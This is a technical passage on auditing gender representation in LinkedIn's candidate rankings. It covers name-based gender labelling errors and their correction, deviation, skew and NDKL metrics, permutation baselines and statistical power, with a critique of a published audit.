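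The method also allows only two genders, which Behzad and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, argue that nobody can legitimately determine an individual's gender by algorithm, because doing so denies people the authority to define it themselves. They accept that inferred labels can still validly measure disparities that affect women as a group. Such labels are unsuitable for measuring discrimination against transgender and nonbinary people, whom they misclassify or leave out. Dong and Wang would allow inference only where it brings a benefit that other reasonable methods can't. An outside audit of LinkedIn seems to meet that condition, provided the auditor publishes totals and not individual labels.

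They also warn against combining name data based on sex at birth with name data based on self-reported gender. Auditors who use commercial services for names missing from the Social Security data should find out which kind of data those services use.

### How labelling errors change the deviation

Suppose the labels are wrong for a proportion e of women and the same proportion of men. If the true share of women in the top k is q, the measured share is

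q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = e + (1 − 2e)q

The first term counts the women with correct labels, and the second counts the men whom the method has labelled as women.

When the benchmark is the retrieved pool, the same errors affect both sides of the comparison. If the true share of women in the pool is p, the measured deviation is

[e + (1 − 2e)p] − [e + (1 − 2e)q] = (1 − 2e)(p − q)

The errors shrink the deviation by the factor 1 − 2e but can't reverse its sign or create one where none exists. With an error rate of 5 per cent, the factor is 0.9, so a true gap of 8 points is measured as 7.2. The audit's race labels, which divided people into non-Hispanic White and everyone else, agreed with hand labels only 72 per cent of the time. If the error rate were the same for both groups, the factor would be 0.44, and any measured racial gap would be less than half its true size.

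Comparison with labour statistics works differently, because the benchmark p* doesn't come from names and contains none of these errors. The measured deviation for women is

p* − e − (1 − 2e)q = (1 − 2e)(p* − q) − e(1 − 2p*)

The deviation shrinks as before, and it also shifts by −e(1 − 2p*). For a benchmark of 20 per cent and an error rate of 5 per cent, the shift is −0.03, which makes women look better represented by 3 percentage points. Among 100 candidates, 20 of them women, the method would on average label one woman as a man and four men as women, and so count 23 women.

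This is enough to hide a real shortfall. If women's true share were 16.7 per cent, the measured share would be 20 per cent and the deviation would appear to be zero. A true gap of 8 points would be measured as 4.2 points.

The direction of the shift depends on which gender is the majority in the occupation. These figures use the BLS percentages for 2025 and an error rate of 5 per cent:

| Occupation | Benchmark (% women) | Shift in women's deviation (points) | True % of women that would look like no gap |
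|---|---|---|---|
| Construction managers | 8.5 | −4.2 | 3.9 |
| Civil engineers | 21.8 | −2.8 | 18.7 |
| Editors | 63.2 | +1.3 | 64.7 |
| Interior designers | 82.8 | +3.3 | 86.4 |

Labelling errors could make a list of construction managers appear to match the benchmark even if it had fewer than half as many women as the benchmark implies. For interior designers, the errors hide a shortage of men. If the audit mislabelled women and men at roughly equal rates, its comparisons with BLS figures probably understate the gaps in occupations where the minority gender was under-represented.

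### Correcting for the errors

An auditor who knows the error rate can reverse the calculation by subtracting e from the measured share and dividing by 1 − 2e. If the rates differ, with a proportion a of women labelled as men and a proportion b of men labelled as women, the estimate becomes

true share = (measured share − b) / (1 − a − b)

In an occupation with few women, b matters most because there are many more men to mislabel. A list that is 20 per cent women would appear to be 21.9 per cent women with VanHelene and colleagues' error rates for Social Security data, and 23.2 per cent with Sebo and colleagues' rates for Genderize.

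The correction works on average but can go badly wrong for a single page. If one of 25 candidates is labelled a woman, the measured share is 4 per cent, and subtracting 5 percentage points gives a negative share. It is better to correct an average over many lists, or to hand-label everyone on the first page or two, where the gap matters most and there are few names to check.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, developed a correction for a harder case, in which an auditor buys two online adverts aimed at the same audience and compares the racial mix of the people who see each one. The platform reports only totals, so the auditor can't check the labels of individual recipients. Imana and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, labelling errors make a real skew look smaller but don't create a false one. Labelling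 errors have the same effect on a comparison between the top ranks and the retrieved pool, because they affect both groups.

Their correction takes error rates from voter records that include race and uses the platform's totals to estimate how the errors carried over to the people who saw each advert. They tested it in simulations with an audience of 10,000, where 47 per cent of the people labelled Black were White. Without the correction, they could not detect the skew when Black users received the advert at roughly 74 to 92 per cent of the normal rate. With the correction, they could. In larger audiences, a narrower range of skews went undetected without the correction.

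The method treats the error rates as exactly known, so it understates the uncertainty in the result. An auditor of ranked lists should carry the uncertainty from the hand-labelled sample through to the corrected deviation. The auditor should also estimate the error rates on the same kind of people as those in the lists, as Imana and colleagues advise for adverts.

These simple corrections may not be enough if the auditor then fits a regression, for example to see whether gender predicts rank among people with similar experience. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that when race is inferred, the estimated effect for each group becomes a weighted mixture of the effects for several groups. Inferred gender could cause the same problem.

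Imana and colleagues also assume that the platform's algorithm responds to people's true race rather than an inferred label. The equivalent assumption for gender may fail at LinkedIn, which they note also infers gender from first names. Genderize's most frequent mistakes in VanHelene and colleagues' test involved the name Andrea, which is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in the United States. If LinkedIn's re-ranking counted an Italian man called Andrea as a woman, an auditor using American name data would probably do the same, and the list would appear balanced under both sets of labels. Hand labels based on photographs would be more likely to reveal the mistake than another name database.

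## Computing the deviation at every rank

Once the candidates have gender labels, the auditor can calculate the deviation at each rank k:

D(k) = p* − n(k)/k

Here p* is the benchmark and n(k) is the number of women among the first k candidates. The k in the fraction counts only candidates with a gender label.

Under the formula above, a positive deviation means a shortage of women, but some researchers subtract the other way round. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) compares people registered with a public employment agency to Barcelona's labour force, and subtracts the benchmark from women's share. Its figure of −26.0 points for real estate and architecture therefore means a shortage of women, and would be +26.0 under our formula. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) also subtracts the benchmark from the group's share, and calls the result "skew", a name that usually refers to a logarithm. In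 *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021), "skew" is a plain ratio, so parity is 1, not 0. Anyone comparing figures from different papers should check which value means parity and which sign means a shortage.

### An example with 25 candidates

Suppose a search for software developers returns 25 people, with women at ranks 4, 9, 14 and 22. The benchmark is 0.20, close to the BLS figure of 20.3 per cent.

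| Rank k | Women so far, n(k) | Women's share | D(k) | Women short, k × D(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.200 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.200 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.250 | −0.050 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.222 | −0.022 | −0.2 |
| 13 | 2 | 0.154 | 0.046 | 0.6 |
| 14 | 3 | 0.214 | −0.014 | −0.2 |
| 21 | 3 | 0.143 | 0.057 | 1.2 |
| 22 | 4 | 0.182 | 0.018 | 0.4 |
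| 25 | 4 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 1.0 |

The last column converts the deviation into a number of people. The deviation is 20 points at rank 3 and 7.5 points at rank 8, but women are 0.6 of a place short at both. The largest shortfall in people is at rank 21, where the deviation is only 5.7 points. A large deviation near the top of the list may therefore represent less than one person.

### Why the curve jumps at the top

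Each new candidate changes the deviation by an amount that depends on the rank. Write s(k) for women's share of the top k, and let x(k) be 1 if the candidate at rank k is a woman and 0 if not. The first k − 1 candidates include (k − 1) × s(k − 1) women, so

s(k) = [(k − 1) × s(k − 1) + x(k)] / k = s(k − 1) + [x(k) − s(k − 1)] / k

Subtracting both sides from p* gives the step rule:

D(k) = D(k − 1) + [s(k − 1) − x(k)] / k

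The numerator's absolute value is never more than 1, so one candidate can move the curve by at most 1/k. This limit is 50 points at rank 2, 4 points at rank 25 and half a point at rank 200. In the example, the woman at rank 4 lowers the deviation by 25 points, and the woman at rank 22 lowers it by 3.9.

Men move the curve too, but in an occupation with few women each man moves it only slightly. A man at rank k raises the deviation by s(k − 1)/k, which is 5 points at rank 5 and 0.8 points at rank 23. The curve therefore drops sharply at each woman and climbs slowly in between. Until the first woman appears, it stays at p* because women's share is zero.

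### Whole-number limits

Only two deviations are possible at rank 1. With a benchmark of 0.20, the deviation is 0.20 if the first candidate is a man and −0.80 if she is a woman, so no ordering could make it zero. At rank k, the deviation can take k + 1 values, spaced 1/k apart. It can be exactly zero only where k × p* is a whole number, which in the example is every fifth rank. With the unrounded benchmark of 20.3 per cent, it could not be zero before rank 1,000.

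Geyik and colleagues allow for this in the rule behind LinkedIn's re-ranking. For every rank k, the number of candidates from a group in the top k should be at least k × p* rounded down and at most k × p* rounded up. This means each group should always be less than one person above or below its target.

If LinkedIn's target were 0.20, the example list would satisfy the rule at the first 19 ranks but break it at ranks 20, 21 and 25, where it is at least one woman short. The rule allows the 20-point deviation at rank 3 but not the 4-point deviation at rank 25. An auditor who finds large deviations in the first few ranks therefore can't conclude from their size alone that LinkedIn's re-ranking has failed.

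### Skew and MinSkew

Skew at k compares the same two shares by dividing instead of subtracting:

skew(k) = ln[ (n(k)/k) / p* ] = ln[ 1 − D(k)/p* ]

Skew is negative when a group is under-represented, so its sign is the opposite of the deviation's. The logarithm makes the scale symmetrical, so a group with twice its target share and a group with half of it get skews of the same size, 0.69 and −0.69. Raising e to the power of the skew recovers the ratio. MinSkew at k is the lowest skew among the groups compared. In the example, men's benchmark is 0.80.

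| Rank k | Women's skew | Men's skew | MinSkew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | undefined | 0.223 | undefined |
| 4 | 0.223 | −0.065 | −0.065 |
| 8 | −0.470 | 0.090 | −0.470 |
| 9 | 0.105 | −0.028 | −0.028 |
| 21 | −0.336 | 0.069 | −0.336 |
| 25 | −0.223 | 0.049 | −0.223 |

MinSkew can't be above zero, because when one group has more than its share, another must have less. A shortage of the smaller group also lowers MinSkew much more than the same shortage of the larger group. In the example, the list has one woman too few at rank 25, which gives a MinSkew of −0.223. One man too few would give −0.051.

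In the 12 queries that Behzad and colleagues used for skew, women's values ranged from about −1.5 to 1.5, while men's mostly stayed within 0.4 of zero. They conclude that deviations were more extreme and variable for women. But when every candidate has a gender label, women's and men's deviations are always equal in size and opposite in sign. Women's skew varies more mainly because the same gap is divided by a smaller benchmark, as in any occupation where women are the minority.

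LinkedIn's 2019 paper contains a slip that could mislead anyone checking their own calculation against it. Geyik and colleagues define skew with the natural logarithm, then give an example in which men are 40 per cent of the qualified candidates and 20 of the top 100. The ratio is 0.5, and they give its natural logarithm as about −0.3. The correct value is −0.69; they appear to have used the base-ten logarithm.

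The slip also casts some doubt on LinkedIn's published results. Before re-ranking, MinSkew at 100 averaged −0.259. Behzad and colleagues interpret this as the worse-off gender having 77 per cent of its target share, which is correct for natural logarithms. If LinkedIn's engineers used base ten, it would mean 55 per cent. Natural logarithms are more likely because the definition uses them. The average after re-ranking, −0.011, is close to parity in either base.

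### Correcting skew for whole numbers

Behzad and colleagues adjust skew for the whole-number limits. At each rank they round k × p* down and up, calculate the skew that each count would give, and take the one closer to zero. This is the smallest attainable skew, and they subtract its size from that of the observed skew:

corrected skew = sign(skew) × ( |skew| − |smallest attainable skew| )

At rank 8 of the example, k × p* is 1.6, so the nearest possible counts are one woman, with a skew of −0.470, and two women, with a skew of 0.223. The list has one woman, so its corrected skew is −(0.470 − 0.223) = −0.247. At rank 25, k × p* is exactly five, so the skew needs no correction and stays at −0.223. In the audit, the correction did not change the patterns, and women's skew at the very top remained well below LinkedIn's −0.011.

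The correction works badly at the ranks where it is most needed. At rank 1, rounding the expected 0.2 women down gives zero, which has no logarithm, so the smallest attainable skew is 1.61, for a woman in first place. A list that starts with a woman therefore gets the ideal corrected skew of zero, while one that starts with a man has no finite value, even though a man in first place is closer to the benchmark in an occupation that is 80 per cent men.

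Applying the same correction to deviations avoids this problem. The smallest attainable deviation at rank 1 is 0.20, so a list that starts with a man has a corrected deviation of zero. The correction reduces the example's deviation from 0.20 to 0.067 at rank 3 and from 0.075 to 0.025 at rank 8, but leaves it at 0.04 at rank 25.

### One number for the whole list

Normalised discounted cumulative Kullback–Leibler divergence (NDKL) combines all the ranks into one figure. At each rank, the auditor multiplies each group's share of the top k by its skew and adds the results:

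d(k) = Σ (group's share of the top k) × (group's skew at k)

This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. At rank 25 of the example it is 0.16 × (−0.2231) + 0.84 × 0.0488 = 0.0053. A group with nobody in the top k contributes zero, so at ranks 1 to 3 the divergence is simply men's skew, 0.223. NDKL is the weighted average of these values:

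NDKL = (1/Z) × Σ d(k) / log₂(k + 1), where Z = Σ 1 / log₂(k + 1)

Both sums run over every rank in the list. In the example, the weighted divergences add up to 0.503 and Z is 8.13, so NDKL is 0.062. An NDKL of zero would mean a perfect match at every rank, which is impossible because the number of candidates of each gender must be a whole number.

About 94 per cent of that 0.062 comes from the first three ranks. The shortfall at rank 21, the largest in the list, contributes almost nothing. Yang and Stoyanovich, whose measure LinkedIn's engineers adapted, calculated the divergence only at every tenth rank. The example's divergences at ranks 10 and 20 are 0 and 0.008, so their version would miss the three men at the top.

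NDKL also counts a surplus of women in the same way as a shortage. If the woman at rank 4 moved up to rank 1, NDKL would rise from 0.062 to 0.222, although the change helps the under-represented group. Geyik and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't show which group is worse off. Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2022), in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, find the same fault in all three of Yang and Stoyanovich's measures. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey of the field, adds that a surplus of women in one part of the list makes the score worse even if it compensates for a shortage elsewhere.

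The scale of NDKL also depends on the benchmark. The divergence at a rank is largest when the smallest group holds every place, and it then equals ln(1/p*) for that group. The maximum is 0.69 for an evenly split occupation, 1.61 for the example and 2.47 for construction managers, 8.5 per cent of whom are women. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) divides by this maximum to put scores on a common scale. Sakai, Kim and Kang (2022), in *A Versatile Framework for Evaluating Ranked Lists in terms of Group Fairness*, prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set of proportions with the average of the two. This divergence has a fixed upper limit and still works when a benchmark is zero.

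The weights, which are meant to reflect how attention falls down the list, are another weak point. Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*, object that logarithmic weights fall too slowly. In a list of 100, the last eight results together would get more attention than the first result. They propose letting the auditor choose how steeply attention falls, which is more realistic but requires knowledge of recruiters' behaviour that an outsider rarely has.

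NDKL is probably most useful to engineers comparing several versions of a ranker on the same queries. An auditor who wants to tell readers what happened to women in a list should use the deviation or the skew.

### Differences and ratios

A difference in shares can make a large disparity look small when the group is rare. If women's share of the top candidates is 4.5 percentage points below the benchmark, women have less than half of their expected places among construction managers (4.0 per cent instead of 8.5), but 94 per cent of them among human resources managers (75.1 per cent instead of 79.6). The skew is −0.75 for construction managers and −0.06 for human resources managers.

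The benchmark also limits how large a deviation can be. A list of construction managers with no women has a deviation of only 8.5 points. An auditor comparing occupations with very different benchmarks should therefore report a ratio alongside the difference. The plain ratio is easier to read than its logarithm, because few readers would recognise a skew of −0.223 as women having 80 per cent of their expected places.

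Ratios cause problems when a count is zero, which is common in the first few ranks. *How Fair is Fairness-aware Representative Ranking and Methods for Fair Ranking* (2021) suggests assigning a large value in such cases, but any average would then depend on the value chosen. Yang and Stoyanovich's ratio measure, which divides the number of women by the number of men, is set to zero whenever either number is zero, so an all-female top ten scores the same as one with no women. The deviation needs no such fix, and it can also handle a benchmark of zero, such as the BLS's 0.0 per cent for bricklayers, where skew would require dividing by zero.

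Ratios are also more sensitive to errors in a small benchmark. Lowering the benchmark by 2 points changes the skew by 0.27 for construction managers and by 0.03 for human resources managers, while the deviation changes by 2 points for both. The deviation is the safer choice for a single list, especially for its first page. The ratio becomes more useful further down the list, where the counts are large enough that one person makes little difference.

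### Combining many queries

A heat map is the fullest way to show many queries together, with a row for each query, a column for each rank and a colour for the deviation. Opposite deviations don't cancel out, and a reader can find any single list. However, the colours don't show how many people a gap represents, so one missing woman at rank 3 looks more serious than ten at rank 200. The absence of a rare group is also hard to see. The colour scale in the audit's heat maps runs to 80 points in each direction, so a list of construction managers with no women would be only faintly coloured.

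A mean curve averages the deviation across queries at each rank. It is easy to read, but shortages in some occupations can cancel surpluses in others. At the employment agency in *Applied and Filtered*, for example, women were slightly over-represented overall, at 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 47.6 per cent of the local labour force, despite the 26-point shortage in real estate and architecture. An auditor can reduce the cancelling by averaging separately over occupations where women are the minority and those where they are the majority.

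In the audit's general searches, women's deviation at rank 25 averaged 4.3 points with a spread of 8.5, so women probably exceeded the benchmark in many of those searches. Men's deviation averaged 1.2 points. The two averages sum to 5.5 points instead of zero, so Behzad and colleagues seem to have included unlabelled candidates in k. If women's benchmark averaged 40 per cent, for example, dividing by labelled candidates only would reduce the 4.3 points to about 2.2.

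Differences in list length can also distort a mean curve. Some pools in the audit's narrow searches were much smaller than others, so an average at rank 300 covers fewer queries than one at rank 50. The curve can rise or fall only because the shorter lists have ended. The auditor should either average the same set of queries at every rank or report the number of queries at each rank.

MinSkew is never positive, so its values cannot cancel out when averaged across lists. But this also means that random variation alone would make the average negative, even if the lists deviated equally in both directions.

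The third option is to set a standard and report the share of queries that meet it. Geyik and colleagues report that 33 per cent of LinkedIn searches were representative before re-ranking and 95 per cent afterwards. A search counted as representative if neither gender fell below its rounded-down target at any rank. This test is strict, and a longer list has more ranks at which it can fail. The list of 25 software developers would fail because it is one woman short at the end, and a list with no women would count as the same failure.

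The result also depends on how large a gap the auditor allows. Sapiezynski and colleagues tested 412 lists from a résumé search site to see whether any plausible pattern of attention would give women and men exposure in line with their numbers. About 8 per cent of the lists failed when the allowed gap was one standard error, and none failed when it was two.

Readers can calculate whichever summary they prefer if the auditor publishes the rank of every woman and every unlabelled candidate, along with the benchmark and the length of each list. For the software developers, the ranks 4, 9, 14 and 22, the benchmark of 0.20 and the list length of 25 are enough to recalculate the deviation, the skew and NDKL.

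## Telling a real disparity from chance

The list of 25 software developers in the previous section began with three men, which gave a deviation of 20 points at rank 3. If women are 20 per cent of the candidates and the order is random, the first three will all be men about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51), so this deviation is not evidence of bias in the software. The auditor therefore needs a random-order baseline, found by shuffling the same candidates repeatedly and measuring how far the shuffled lists deviate.

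### How far a shuffled list strays

Suppose a list has N people and a proportion p of them are women. Over many shuffles, women's share of the top k averages p. Its standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is

SD = √[ p(1 − p)/k × (N − k)/(N − 1) ]

The first fraction shrinks as k grows, because one person matters less in a larger group. The second allows for the pool running out, and it reaches zero at the end of the list, where the top k is simply everyone. These are the values for a list of 200 people, 60 of them women:

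| Rank k | SD of women's share (points) | SD of the number of women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 14.2 | 1.4 |
| 25 | 8.6 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 150 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A shuffled list therefore deviates most at the top and settles towards zero further down, although nothing has favoured either gender.

Women made up 3 of the 25 civil engineers in the first section, or 12 per cent, which is 8 percentage points below the benchmark of 20 per cent. Random draws from a large pool with the benchmark share of women would produce three women or fewer 23 per cent of the time. If all three were at ranks 23 to 25, the first 20 places would have no women, which happens by chance only 1.2 per cent of the time. That figure overstates the evidence because rank 20 was chosen after seeing the list. Someone who searches the whole curve for its most striking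 point has a good chance of finding a large gap even when the order is random.

### Building a chance band

Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *hyperFA*IR*, build the baseline by shuffling. For a recruiter's list, the auditor can leave hidden profiles at their original ranks, shuffle the gender labels among everyone else, and record women's share down to each rank. After several thousand shuffles, the middle 95 per cent of the shares at each rank form a chance band. In the list of 200, about 94 per cent of shuffles put between 4 and 11 women on the first page of 25, so a share anywhere from 16 to 44 per cent would not be unusual.

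A simpler method treats each place as an independent draw, like tossing a weighted coin. This works near the top of a long list, but it is too lenient further down because it doesn't account for the pool shrinking as people are placed. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues applied both methods to a university's ranking of its students, in which everyone in about the bottom 30 per cent was a man. Shuffling flagged the list as unusual, with a probability of 1.7 per cent, but the coin method did not. The two methods start to differ once k is more than about a tenth of the pool, as it is at rank 25 in a list of 200.

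A 95 per cent band is correct for one rank chosen in advance. A curve with 100 ranks has many chances to leave the band, so far more than 5 per cent of shuffled lists will leave it somewhere. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, proposed testing every rank for a shortage and worked out how strict each test must be. Using the coin method, they found that a list of 100 with an expected share of 30 per cent needs a threshold of 2.2 per cent at each rank to keep the overall false alarm rate at 10 per cent. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues used shuffling and put the threshold at 1.59 per cent.

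The stricter threshold for testing the whole curve flags fewer lists. In a pool of 100 candidates with 30 women, the first 25 places should contain 7.5 women on average. A single test at 10 per cent would flag a list with four women or fewer in those places, but the test for the whole curve would flag only two or fewer.

To find the threshold by shuffling, the auditor calculates the probability of so few women at each rank of each shuffled list, and keeps the smallest probability for each list. The threshold is the value that 10 per cent of these minimums fall at or below. The real list's single p-value is the proportion of shuffled lists whose minimum is at or below its own. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues recommend about 1.5 million shuffles to estimate these proportions to within 0.1 percentage points. By the same formula, 10,000 shuffles are accurate to about 1.2 points, which is enough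 unless the result is close to the threshold.

Comparing a real list with random shuffles can also change how we interpret it. Zehlike and colleagues give the example of a search for economists on XING, a job site used mostly in German-speaking countries. The first 10 results included one woman and the first 40 included 11, and they describe this kind of unevenness as a systematic disadvantage. But randomly shuffling those 40 people would put one woman or none in the top 10 about 15 per cent of the time.

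Even a curve that clearly leaves the band shows only that rank and gender are related. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) that a shuffling test can give a positive result because two groups differ in the features a model uses, even if the model is fair. For example, if the women in a pool had less experience than the men, a ranker that counted only years of experience would give a positive result.

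They also warn about using shuffling to compare the averages of two groups with different spreads. Suppose an auditor compares 10 searches for trades, where deviations have a spread of 15 points, with 40 searches for office jobs, where the spread is 5. If the true averages are equal, a test meant to give false alarms 5 per cent of the time would give them about 25 per cent of the time. The remedy is to divide the difference in averages by its standard error, both in the real data and in every shuffle.

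### Neighbouring ranks and repeated days

The top 50 includes everyone in the top 25, so deviations at the two cutoffs tend to rise and fall together. In a shuffled list of 200, the correlation between women's shares at ranks 25 and 50 is 0.65, and between ranks 24 and 25 it is 0.98. If the top 25 has four women too few by chance, a deviation of 16 points, the top 50 will still be about 7 points short on average, even when ranks 26 to 50 are filled at random. A shortage at ranks 25, 50, 75 and 100 is therefore much weaker evidence than four independent shortages would be.

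This is also why the thresholds for a whole curve are not even stricter. If 100 ranks were independent, each would need a threshold of about 0.1 per cent, roughly twenty times stricter than the one Zehlike and colleagues calculated. An auditor who used the 0.1 per cent threshold would miss many real disparities.

Repeating the searches on different days has a similar problem. In the audit's job-title searches, 39 per cent of the women and 34 per cent of the men in the first 25 places had dropped out by the next day. After four days, 81 per cent of the women and 73 per cent of the men had dropped out. The top 100 changed more slowly, losing about 12 per cent overnight and 32 per cent over four days.

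The overlap between days' results can be used to estimate roughly how much information the extra days add. If gender has nothing to do with rank, the correlation between two days' results is about equal to the proportion of people they share. With an average correlation r between days, m days provide as much information as m / [1 + (m − 1)r] independent lists. The average overlap across five days is about 44 per cent for the top 25 and 81 per cent for the top 100, so five days of searching are equivalent to about 1.8 independent lists at rank 25 and only 1.2 at rank 100.

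In a more extreme example, Sapiezynski and colleagues ran one query on a dating site 672 times in a week. The 67,200 places they collected in the results contained only 4,407 different people. Repeating the query gave a precise picture of what the site showed for it, but could not show whether other queries would have produced the same pattern.

The safest approach is to average each search's results across days and count the search as one observation. A statistical model that allows for differences between queries serves much the same purpose, and Behzad and colleagues used one when they compared MinSkew with LinkedIn's published figure. Similar searches can also return the same people. At least five of the eight queries the auditors added in May were for some kind of software engineer, so they may provide fewer than eight independent observations.

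### Sampling error in the labour statistic

To compare a ranked list with a labour benchmark p*, the auditor should model chance by filling each place at random, with probability p* of choosing a woman. The share of women in the top k then has a standard deviation of √[p*(1 − p*)/k], which is 8.3 percentage points for civil engineers at rank 25. Shuffling the list is the wrong baseline for this comparison because it preserves the list's overall share of women, which may be well above or below the share in the occupation.

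The benchmark has its own sampling error, which is independent of the luck of the draw, so the two combine as

total SD = √[ p*(1 − p*)/k + se² ]

where se is the standard error of the benchmark. The earlier rough estimate for civil engineers was one to two points. Taking 1.5, the total at rank 25 rises from 8.3 to 8.4 points, which hardly matters. At rank 200 it rises from 2.9 to 3.3.

The benchmark's error matters more when the auditor combines several lists for the same occupation. With 50 independent first pages of civil engineers, the error from the lists falls to 1.2 points, but the benchmark's error stays at 1.5 because all 50 share the same benchmark. If the auditor instead averages over 32 different occupations, benchmark errors of 1.5 points each would contribute only about 0.3 points. Averaging does not remove a consistent mismatch, however, such as a national benchmark used for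 a city where women's share tends to be higher.

### The audit compared with shuffled lists

Behzad and colleagues gave the candidates in their searches random ranks and compared the average deviations with the real ones. These are the averages in percentage points:

| Group and lists | Rank 25 | Rank 50 | Rank 75 | Rank 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, job-title searches | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
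| Women, narrower searches | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Women, shuffled lists | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Men, job-title searches | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Men, narrower searches | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Men, shuffled lists | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.9 |

At rank 25, the women's and men's shuffled averages add up to 5.8 points, which suggests that unlabelled candidates hold about 5.8 per cent of the places. Both averages would be close to zero if everyone had a gender label and the benchmark were the list's own gender mix. Subtracting the shuffled average from the real one should remove most of the effect of the missing labels, provided the unlabelled candidates are spread fairly evenly through the lists.

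At rank 25, women's deviation is higher than the shuffled average by 1.6 percentage points in the job-title searches and 1.9 in the narrower ones. Men's deviation is lower than the shuffled average by 1.9 and 2.0 points, respectively. Each difference is roughly two percentage points, or half a place on a page of 25.

In the job-title searches, the excess disappears by rank 50, where women's deviation is slightly smaller than in the shuffled lists. In the narrower searches, the excess rises from 1.2 points at rank 50 to 2.1 at rank 100. These figures don't fit the paper's description of deviations that gradually decrease in both sets of searches.

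The spread across queries is much larger than the excess. At rank 25, women's deviation has a spread of 8.5 points in the job-title searches, 9.0 in the narrower ones and 9.1 in the shuffled lists. These are almost certainly standard deviations, since the formula gives 8.6 for a typical list of 200. The shuffled lists vary about as much as the real ones, so nearly all the variation between queries could be chance.

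The tables don't give the number of queries, but the audit's charts include 32 job-title searches and 30 narrower ones. With those counts, the standard errors of the two averages are 1.5 and 1.6 points, so each excess is little more than one standard error. Combined, the two sets average an excess of 1.7 points, with a standard error of 1.1. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 3.9 points, which includes both no disparity and a loss of nearly one place per page. If there were no real disparity, chance would produce an average at least this far from the baseline about 12 per cent of the time.

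That calculation treats the shuffled average as exact. If the auditors shuffled each list only once, the baseline has its own sampling error and the figure rises to about 28 per cent.

Behzad and colleagues conclude that the differences are "unlikely to be fully explained by random variation alone". That conclusion is too strong for the averages at rank 25. Both sets of searches show differences in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real disparity, but the men's results add little because they largely mirror the women's.

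Using heat maps, the authors report that women were under-represented in the first 25 ranks of nearly every narrower query. Missing candidates inflate that count, and so does chance, because if a pool is 30 per cent women, 70 per cent of shuffled lists will start with a man. The average and spread at rank 25 also suggest that women were above the benchmark in about three of every ten narrower queries. A fair test would count the queries with a shortage of women at a chosen rank and compare the total with that from shuffled lists.

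The audit's results for skew are a little stronger than those for deviation, but less consistent. At rank 25, women's average skew was −0.253 in the job-title searches and −0.144 in the narrower ones, compared with −0.105 in shuffled lists. The first difference is about 1.8 standard errors and the second about 0.5. Combined, they come to about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Skew and deviation are calculated from the same lists, so the skew results are the same evidence on a different scale.

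Two effects explain the negative skew in the shuffled lists. Logarithms give more weight to a shortage than to an equal surplus, which lowers the average skew by about 0.04 at rank 25 when women are 30 per cent of the pool. Missing candidates lower it by another 0.06 if they hold 5.8 per cent of the places. The total of −0.10 is almost exactly the audit's figure.

### What the tables leave out

The audit's most important omission is its benchmark. For the job-title searches, this could be the BLS percentage or women's share of the first 200 candidates, and the spread of the deviations suggests the second. At ranks 25, 50, 75 and 100, the spread is 8.5, 6.4, 4.5 and 3.6 points, close to the 8.6, 5.6, 4.2 and 3.2 given by the formula for a shuffled list of 200 with 30 per cent women. With a BLS benchmark, chance alone would give a spread of 4.6 points at rank 100, and differences between New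 York and the country as a whole would add to that.

This is only an inference, and the spread of the shuffled lists doesn't fully fit it. The spread at rank 100 is 6.7 points for women, perhaps because the baseline combines searches with very different numbers of hidden candidates. But if the benchmark is the first 200 candidates, the comparison tests only whether women rank lower within those 200, not whether the gap with labour statistics is due to chance.

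The tables also don't show how many times the auditors shuffled each list, or whether they used one day per query or several. Skew is undefined for pages with no women because it uses a logarithm, and how the auditors handled those pages is unclear. Leaving them out would make women look better represented than they were.

### How many searches would settle it

The number of independent searches needed to detect an average gap is approximately

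n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread / gap)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap. With a spread of 9 points, detecting a gap of 2 points takes about 160 searches. A gap of 1 point would take about 640, and a gap of 4 points about 40.

With 62 searches, the audit had roughly a 40 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of 2 points. The lack of a statistically significant result is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is unbiased.

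The auditors could have collected enough data without running more searches. In each round, they ran the same 40 job-title searches on five days, for a total of 200. With 200 different searches, the standard error would have been about 0.6 points, and a gap of 2 points would have been clearly distinguishable from chance. Repeating the searches was useful for studying how rankings change from day to day, but it added less information about the average gap than new searches would have.

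An auditor can get more searches by using the same job titles in several cities. Sapiezynski and colleagues, for example, analysed résumé data from 35 search terms in 20 US cities. If a ranker treats a job title the same way everywhere, lists for that title are not fully independent, and the auditor should allow for this when calculating the standard error. Shuffling each list thousands of times also helps, because with a single shuffle per list, noise in the baseline would raise the number of searches needed from 160 to about 320.

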